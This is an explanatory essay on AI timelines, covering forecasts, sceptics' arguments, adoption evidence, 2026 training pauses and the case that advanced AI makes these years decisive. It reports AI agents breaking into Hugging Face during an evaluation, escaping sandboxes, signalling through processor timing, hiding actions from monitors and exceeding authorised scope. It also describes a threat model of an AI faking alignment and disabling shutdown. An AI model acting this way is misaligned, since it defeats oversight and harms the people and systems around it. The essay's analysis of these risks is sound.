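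The misses are also correlated. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue all rose faster than expected, largely because one trend sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Suppose each miss is twice as likely if forecasters generally underestimate the speed of AI progress as it is if they don't. Someone who starts at 50% and treats five misses as independent would become 97% sure that forecasters underestimate it. If all five have the same cause, they should count as one miss, which would make that person 67% sure.

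The forecasting record is good evidence against forecasts that assume AI progress will return to its pre-2024 pace, but weak evidence about how much work remains between high benchmark scores and AGI. Epoch AI quotes Patel's earlier summary that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The main exception is revenue, which has come far sooner than either group expected.

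The share of work that people do with AI's help would be a better test than another benchmark. According to Portfolio, the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so reaching 18% five years later would take growth of only about 26% a year. Todd forecasts 12% by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, the share would have to grow about 45% a year, and at that pace it would pass 18% in early 2029. If it reaches 18% in 2027 instead, experts will have underestimated AI's usefulness as badly as they underestimated its test scores, and a date like 2050 will be much harder to defend.

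## Why do others expect slower change?

People expect slow change for two different reasons. Some think AI itself will improve more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, because today's methods have flaws that more computing power won't fix. Others accept that AI may improve very quickly, but expect people and organisations to need decades to reorganise around it. Evidence against the first view often doesn't weaken the second. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the idea that AI is a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might not have understood the thesis, which is about how society adopts AI.

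The results of 2026 have weakened many arguments about what AI can't do, but the evidence on AI's wider effects still mostly favours slow change.

### Learning from little practice

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to start his own company, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text lacks the understanding of the physical world that a small child gets from watching and touching things. His objection is to the method and doesn't imply a very long wait. In late 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

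In 2023 he had also argued, more specifically, that because a language model writes one token at a time, its errors build up as the answer gets longer. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Reasoning models have contradicted this. They often do better when they write more, because they can notice a mistake and go back, which the formula assumes they can't do.

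Other critics point to how much practice AI needs. After studying human games, DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the level of top players. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, less than a two-thousandth as much. For many jobs, that much data will never exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, for instance.

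ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by putting a player into unfamiliar games with no instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Companies can train on similar games, so these scores may overstate the model's ability, but people who took such puzzles as proof of a lasting limit were wrong.

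Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, put AGI about a decade away in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One of his reasons was that models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving from experience after training. A new employee gets better over months, while a model starts every task from the same place unless someone gives it notes. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that people also get better at thinking about a problem as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and return much more efficient. He found that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting, and that little of it addresses this kind of improvement.

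In the same interview, Karpathy complained that coding agents had been of little use on an unusual project of his. That complaint became outdated sooner, as by January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code.

### Reliability

Karpathy's years at Tesla gave him another reason to expect a long wait. In his experience, raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Self-driving cars gave smooth demonstration rides in the early 2010s, and companies then spent more than a decade working on the rare failures.

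Narayanan's team has tried to measure this directly. It tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, using two benchmarks and 10 to 12 measures of reliability. The measures included whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes to its surroundings, and can tell when it has failed. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

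An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. METR's results for GPT-5 were closer to the first case, though a company would still need to know in advance which tasks the model could do.

A five-point gain could also be more impressive than it sounds. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

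Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks handle unfamiliar cases badly and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The year's results in mathematics counted against him, because he had dismissed a forecast of them as fantasy in July 2025. He has a partial defence, because he also argued that month that models such as o3 owed some of their success to running ordinary computer code, the kind of hybrid he recommends, and many of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with versions that a conventional program can check. But if companies can fix a flaw in neural networks by adding such tools, the flaw is a poor reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

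### How many steps are left

In April 2025, Ege Erdil of Mechanize expected AI to be able to take over remote jobs in about 2045. He argued that AI had gained a major new ability, such as fluent language or reasoning, roughly each time compute grew a thousandfold. He thought several abilities were still missing, including staying coherent over a long project, but that companies could probably afford only one or two more thousandfold increases before compute growth slowed.

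The growth in time horizons since then counts against part of this argument, because models have become much better at long projects without anything like a thousandfold increase in compute. Erdil's list of missing abilities may still have been too short, and nobody knows how to count any abilities it left out.

That uncertainty is central to Toby Ord's view. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave several reasons why transformative AI, for which his median is 2038, could take more than a decade:

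- Models go from poor scores to near-perfect ones on test after test, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains beyond the current tests or ten.
- Money and chips can't keep growing at the recent rate.
- The recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. An AI learning by trial and error to run a profitable café would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.
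- Progress may need rare new ideas of the kind that founded the field, and models haven't shown that they can produce them.

Ord uses mathematics to illustrate the last point. He was impressed when AI disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that mathematicians hadn't linked. But mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, and occasionally someone invents a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Calculators and algebra software each took over a large part of mathematicians' work without ending the profession. He gave the interview before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September. That result is harder than the Erdős one, but it answers a question people had already posed.

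The best direct evidence on open-ended research supports him, though there isn't much of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and a budget of a few thousand dollars. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' human authors, who had worked on the questions for months, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers can't show much about a trend, but the test is a good one because the answers weren't online for a model to copy.

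Ord's argument has held up better in 2026 than the others because it doesn't depend on any particular limit. For the same reason, it supports a wide range of arrival dates more than it supports a late one. Ord accepts that if nobody knows how many steps remain, there may be only one, and he says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the case for slow effects in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. (Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, objects reasonably enough that something on the scale of electricity still sounds pretty abnormal.) They divide the path from research to economic change into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software:

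1. **Methods.** Researchers build more capable models, and this can happen fast.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
3. **Early adoption.** People try the product, get it wrong and learn better habits.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations change their structure to suit the technology. Firms might stop buying mass-market software and have AI write their own, for example. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has barely begun.

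Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners realised they could send power anywhere in the building and rearranged their factories around the production line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers.

Safety-critical uses are slowest because developers can't learn quickly from mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round put people at risk. In other fields, much of what organisations know isn't written down, so each may have to go through its own slow trial and error.

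The usual reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free, and that the 40% figure does not distinguish people who use AI once a week from people who use it all day.

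In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a research group to study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how soon those effects arrive. They think the obstacles can be reduced. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they want to know how to make trials faster. Their forecast of decades therefore depends partly on how hard people try to remove the obstacles.

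### What has happened in firms so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. On an unchanged question, the share that had rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The share would pass 50% in spring 2031 if it kept rising by half a point a month, or at about the start of 2030 if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. A firm can also answer yes without having changed much about how it works.

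Large firms have adopted AI faster, but with little effect on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the pattern seen with electricity, but profits are an imperfect measure because if every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may pass the savings to customers.

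Software should show AI's effects first, since programmers adopted it earliest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Narayanan's description of the job fits these numbers well. He says coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job goes about 1.27 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that to only 1.5. The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and measures an increase in activity, not speed. For output to grow much further, though, AI would have to help with the other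 two thirds of the work.

The evidence on jobs is more disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare young workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work with young workers in other jobs. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19%.

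Critics reply that technology companies cut hiring in 2022, when interest rates rose and before AI could do much of the work. The study tries to address this by comparing workers within the same firm. That removes anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, but it doesn't remove a fall in demand for junior programmers at every firm. The gap has kept growing as AI has improved, which makes interest rates a less convincing explanation than they were in 2025.

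Other evidence points to small effects on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found essentially no effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before capable agents existed. Narayanan says that whenever he and Kapoor looked into a company that had blamed layoffs on AI, it was under financial pressure. The number of radiologists has grown in the decade since Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be nearly extinct within five years. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate".

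Employment is a weak test of AI's abilities, however. If AI does half of a translator's work and cheaper translation doubles demand, employment stays the same. A large change in how people work could therefore go unnoticed in employment figures for years.

### Do AI companies have to wait?

An AI company doesn't need hospitals or law firms to reorganise before it automates its own research. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that companies might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that this would utterly transform the economy. If he's right, the slow stages could matter much less, because a far more capable AI might find ways around them.

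In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads. He argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole research process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task. People would be left with the hard-to-define work in between, which would then limit the pace of progress. He also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will converge on the same ideas. Anthropic's chart still showed none of its research at the highest level of automation.

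Other sceptics doubt the feedback is strong enough. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects a year or more of rapid progress but thinks friction will prevent runaway improvement. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but adds little ability to solve harder ones. He admits the experimental data are thin. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents, may be a counterexample.

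Narayanan's most important answer is that even a successful automated laboratory would face obstacles outside it. A new medical treatment, for example, may need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Ord similarly compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate still applying for entry-level jobs. It would lack relationships, trust and the experience of living through a business cycle. He thinks this could cause a delay of six months to 20 years, depending on the job. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that better AI will remove fewer of these barriers than people assume.

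This argument is convincing for medicine and most of the economy. It is less convincing for AI research, where companies can test many ideas on their own computers. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research a lot even while people still do the work between the tasks AI does. AI companies need revenue from customers to buy their next chips, but that revenue has grown quickly even at today's level of adoption.

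It also works less well for risk. The 2025 essay holds that AI's dangers come mainly from deploying it, so the pace of research isn't directly relevant to them. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that nobody had deployed in a business broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Narayanan accepts part of this point. He says that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and that people could lose control in a fully closed loop.

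### What would count against each view by the end of 2028

The strongest evidence against the view that AI's abilities will come slowly would be a model that starts an ordinary job without special training and, after a few months, does it as well as a capable person who started the same day. That would answer the objections about both learning and reliability. In research, the equivalent would be a larger version of the Kirgis test in which the human authors accept most of the agents' papers.

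Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description and making a Nobel-level discovery.

If a company built transformative AI early with a design very different from language models, LeCun's claim about language models would not be refuted, but anyone who had used it to argue for a late date would have been wrong. Early arrival would count less against Ord's forecast than against the others. His 80% interval starts about three years out, so he gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI before 2029.

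The view that AI's effects will come slowly is easier to test because the measures already exist. The thresholds in the last column are only suggestions.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would count against slow effects by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 22% | Above 60% (current trends give 36–40%) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | Above 60% |
| Rise in software releases due to AI | 30% | Above 100%, with downloads rising too |
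| Share of American working hours in which AI helps | 5.7% (end of 2025) | Above 25% |

One of these alone could be a quirk of measurement. If three or four happened, organisations would be adapting in years rather than decades, and the comparison with electricity would be wrong. If a company announced a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but these figures had barely moved by the end of 2028, the AI Futures Project would have been right about AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy.

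## Could companies or governments slow AI development?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That assumption has been harder to make since the summer of 2026. OpenAI has since paused training twice, Anthropic has delayed its next model, and the heads of both have asked for limits on their own companies and their rivals. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and by early December no government had ordered one. A slowdown would have to be far larger than any tried so far to push a 2027 milestone past 2028.

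### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

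The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. In one experiment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents that were supposed to be isolated passed information to each other through tiny differences in processor timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models offline.

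Security questions remained after the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

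Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That held back one version of the product, and Epoch AI has since tested a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic announced in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security teams with more than 100 people to follow, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets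 better at flagging misuse.

The last column below gives the most progress each pause could have prevented, assuming progress stopped completely. It uses the growth rates given earlier, 16.4 points a year for OpenAI and 29 for Anthropic, each measured on that company's own version of the index.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Release-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
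| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear, as other training continued |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 3.3 points |

The neighbouring models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, so no benchmark could detect the loss from either OpenAI pause. The loss from Anthropic's delay might eventually be detectable, but it should be well below 3.3 points because Anthropic's other research continues.

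Capability growth has shown no sign of slowing so far. METR was at Anthropic from August to October and found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. KSL points out that Amodei published his first call for a slowdown during that period. METR didn't examine OpenAI, and its assessment ended before Anthropic's pretraining delay began. The summer pauses were also meant to fix security holes, so it would be unfair to call them failed attempts to slow the whole field. But a company can evidently pause its riskiest work and call for restraint in the same quarter that its progress speeds up.

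### What has been agreed

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The effort would build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but the signatories didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

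On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

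On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves, but it has no legal force. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios article of 2 December, sums up the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

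In September, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

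None of these agreements limits how fast anyone trains a model. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules at the same summit. His government had tightened limits on chip exports to China shortly before it, and those limits may well slow Chinese AI more than the dialogue does. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

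### How much time the proposals would buy

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most specific would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

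A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research go 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, and the new one 1.8 times. Then the wait delays progress by only about 10 days. If the new model would have raised the speed from 2 to 4 times, the delay is 45 days. A company that trained three such models a year would lose about a month a year in the first case and four and a half months in the second. Amodei aptly compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor, since it does little while AI's help grows slowly and much more if that help starts to grow rapidly. Anthropic would lose between two days and a week per model under its 14-day version.

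Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This could delay development by years or not at all, depending on the thresholds, which nobody has set. OpenAI made a similar proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI is right to want other tests as well.

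In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If a superhuman AI researcher were 12 months away, gaining a year would require halving the pace of development immediately. Anthropic would return to roughly its pace in 2024 and 2025, which few people called slow at the time. If the slowdown started six months later, the remaining six months of work would have to take 18 months, so the pace would have to fall to a third of its original level. Gaining two years from that point would require cutting the pace to a fifth.

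### The argument over pacing

Amodei argues that safety work needs time to catch up and that researchers can now use that time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, which left little to study. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, because they think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

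Competition is the most immediate obstacle. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Google backed a slower pace in September and then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some people also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. After an earlier statement by the company, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to carry on at full speed. The pretraining delay is slight evidence against Giansiracusa's view, especially as Anthropic announced it eleven days after listing on the stock market, but the delay is only six weeks long.

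Competition with China is a harder objection to answer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a unilateral delay of a year or two could erase the lead. He would protect it with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Zvi thinks the lead that matters is larger, because catching up with a frontier model is easier than pushing well beyond it. He may be right, but an American president who slowed development on that basis would be taking a large risk, and the current president has shown no wish to take it.

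A delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he's right about the medicine, a two-year delay would mean a great many more deaths from disease. The delay would be worthwhile only if it substantially reduced the chance of something worse.

Someone would also have to enforce the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of the complaint about cost. It doesn't address the objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that the incumbents would be writing the rules and that nobody has explained how to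 keep the regulator honest. Zvi supports the plan but worries that a company could meet the risk-reporting requirement only on paper. Companies may also need the government's help to coordinate legally.

So single companies will probably continue to make short pauses. A 30% chance of a binding slowdown of a year or more before the end of 2028 seems defensible, though there is no track record to base it on. The most plausible cause would be an incident much worse than the attack on Hugging Face, since it took that attack to prompt even the steps taken so far.

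### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

The calculation used earlier for a 2027 forecast works for any date. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the milestone's overall chance of arriving by then is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. That chance would be lower if a slowdown were more likely or more effective.

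| Chance of a slowdown | Overall, if it cuts the chance of arrival to 10% | Overall, if it cuts the chance only to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 48% |
| 30% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |

Pauses like those of 2026 would barely move the 50%, so counting them as slowdowns would make the adjustment far too large.

People are more likely to slow AI down when it is moving fast and frightening them, but the simple formula also treats a slowdown as equally likely at any speed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, where the milestone arrives by 2028 unless someone intervenes, or a slow path, where it doesn't. If a slowdown has a 50% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one, its overall chance is still 30%. If it prevents arrival four times in five, as in the first example, the chance of the milestone by 2028 is 30%, not the 38% that the simple formula gives.

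The slowdown also has to come in time. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, only 13 months away. A law passed in autumn 2027 would hardly affect that chance. If there is a 15% chance that a large slowdown starts soon enough, and a 5% chance that such AI would still arrive before 2028 if it did, their range falls to about 31–56%. A milestone expected in 2030 leaves much more time to act, so the adjustment should usually be larger.

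The Metaculus forecasts don't need adjusting for a possible slowdown. Metaculus forecasters were asked when something will happen, so their answers should already allow for pauses and laws, and adjusting for these again would count them twice. Zvi says his dates would get later if companies or governments acted together, so his figure of a little under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 needs adjusting for that possibility.

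A school system or a pension fund that has to prepare for whatever happens should plan with the overall figure, 38% in the first example. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown needs the 50% and the 10% separately, because the difference between them is how much a successful campaign could change the probability.

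## Would the arrival of advanced AI make these years unusually decisive?

Delaying advanced AI by a year or two is worth much more if people won't be able to undo what they decide around the time it arrives. Many people who expect AI soon think this is the case. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI would pack many developments into a short time.
2. Some of the results would be very hard to reverse.
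3. Human decisions would have less influence afterwards.
4. Therefore, the years just before and during the change carry unusual weight.

Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect the important years to be in the 2040s, because it includes no claim about when they will come.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in ten years, unless people agree to slow down. This depends on automated research continuing to speed up, which is uncertain. In a summary for Forethought's newsletter, they say the acceleration may well begin before 2030.

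They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

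Technology advancing ten times as fast would make decisions harder because human thinking and institutions are hard to speed up. If people also thought and negotiated ten times as fast, history would go the same way, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

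They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adapt, all this technology is unlikely to reach ordinary life within ten years. Their argument is less reassuring about weapons and surveillance, because one determined government can adopt them without waiting for the rest of the economy.

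Karnofsky (2021), in *The "most important century" blog post series*, makes a similar case about the 21st century as a whole. He argues that AI could bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. He also thinks the present is abnormal because the economy can't keep growing at its current rate for much longer. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he compares our situation to being on a rocket that took off five seconds ago.

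### What would be hard to reverse

**Loss of control to AI systems.** So far, a company can withdraw a faulty AI model. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how companies could lose that ability. A capable AI with goals of its own might behave well during training so that it could gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

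**Seizure of power by a small group.** Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Loyal AI systems could do all these jobs, which would remove that check. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone. A more capable AI couldn't reverse the seizure later if the same people controlled it.

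**Early rules for new technologies.** Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has been in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly 60 years. Governments may also have to decide whether AI systems can own property or vote. If every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to the systems that copied themselves fastest, and they could then vote against any change to the rule.

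Some of these outcomes could be reversed, as when governments renegotiate a treaty, but human extinction could not. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make regimes and laws last longer than they have in the past. Religions and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions exactly. AI could preserve a regime's values just as exactly, and also enforce them.

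Karnofsky goes further in *The Most Important Century*, where he suggests that this century's transition could shape stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admits that his main discussion of such "lock-in" is "pretty hand-wavy". That criticism is fair, and every human regime so far has eventually fallen or changed. But the basic argument also holds for much shorter periods. If a dictatorship would last only a century, the years in which people could still prevent it would be very important.

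### Why later decisions might count for less

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that getting superintelligence to share people's goals is not enough, because some opportunities will be gone before it can help. They accept that it could solve some other problems, such as advanced nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late.

A deal to share power is the clearest example. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner would control everything. They could agree in advance that the loser gets 20%. If each side values resources by their square root, the first fifth is worth much more to it than the last. The deal is worth 0.67 to each side, while an all-or-nothing race is worth only 0.5. But once one side has won, it gets 0.89 by keeping the deal and 1 by breaking it. Both should therefore want the deal beforehand, but it has to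 be binding before anyone knows who will win.

### The low odds of living at the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is quite unlikely. He measures a time's influence by the expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources then instead of investing it. The question matters to anyone deciding whether to give money now or later, because money invested at a 5% real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

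He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, for example the top million. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, a randomly chosen person has a one-in-100-million chance of being in that group. If humanity settles other stars, the chance is far lower. To raise one in 100 million to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance might supply a factor of 3.

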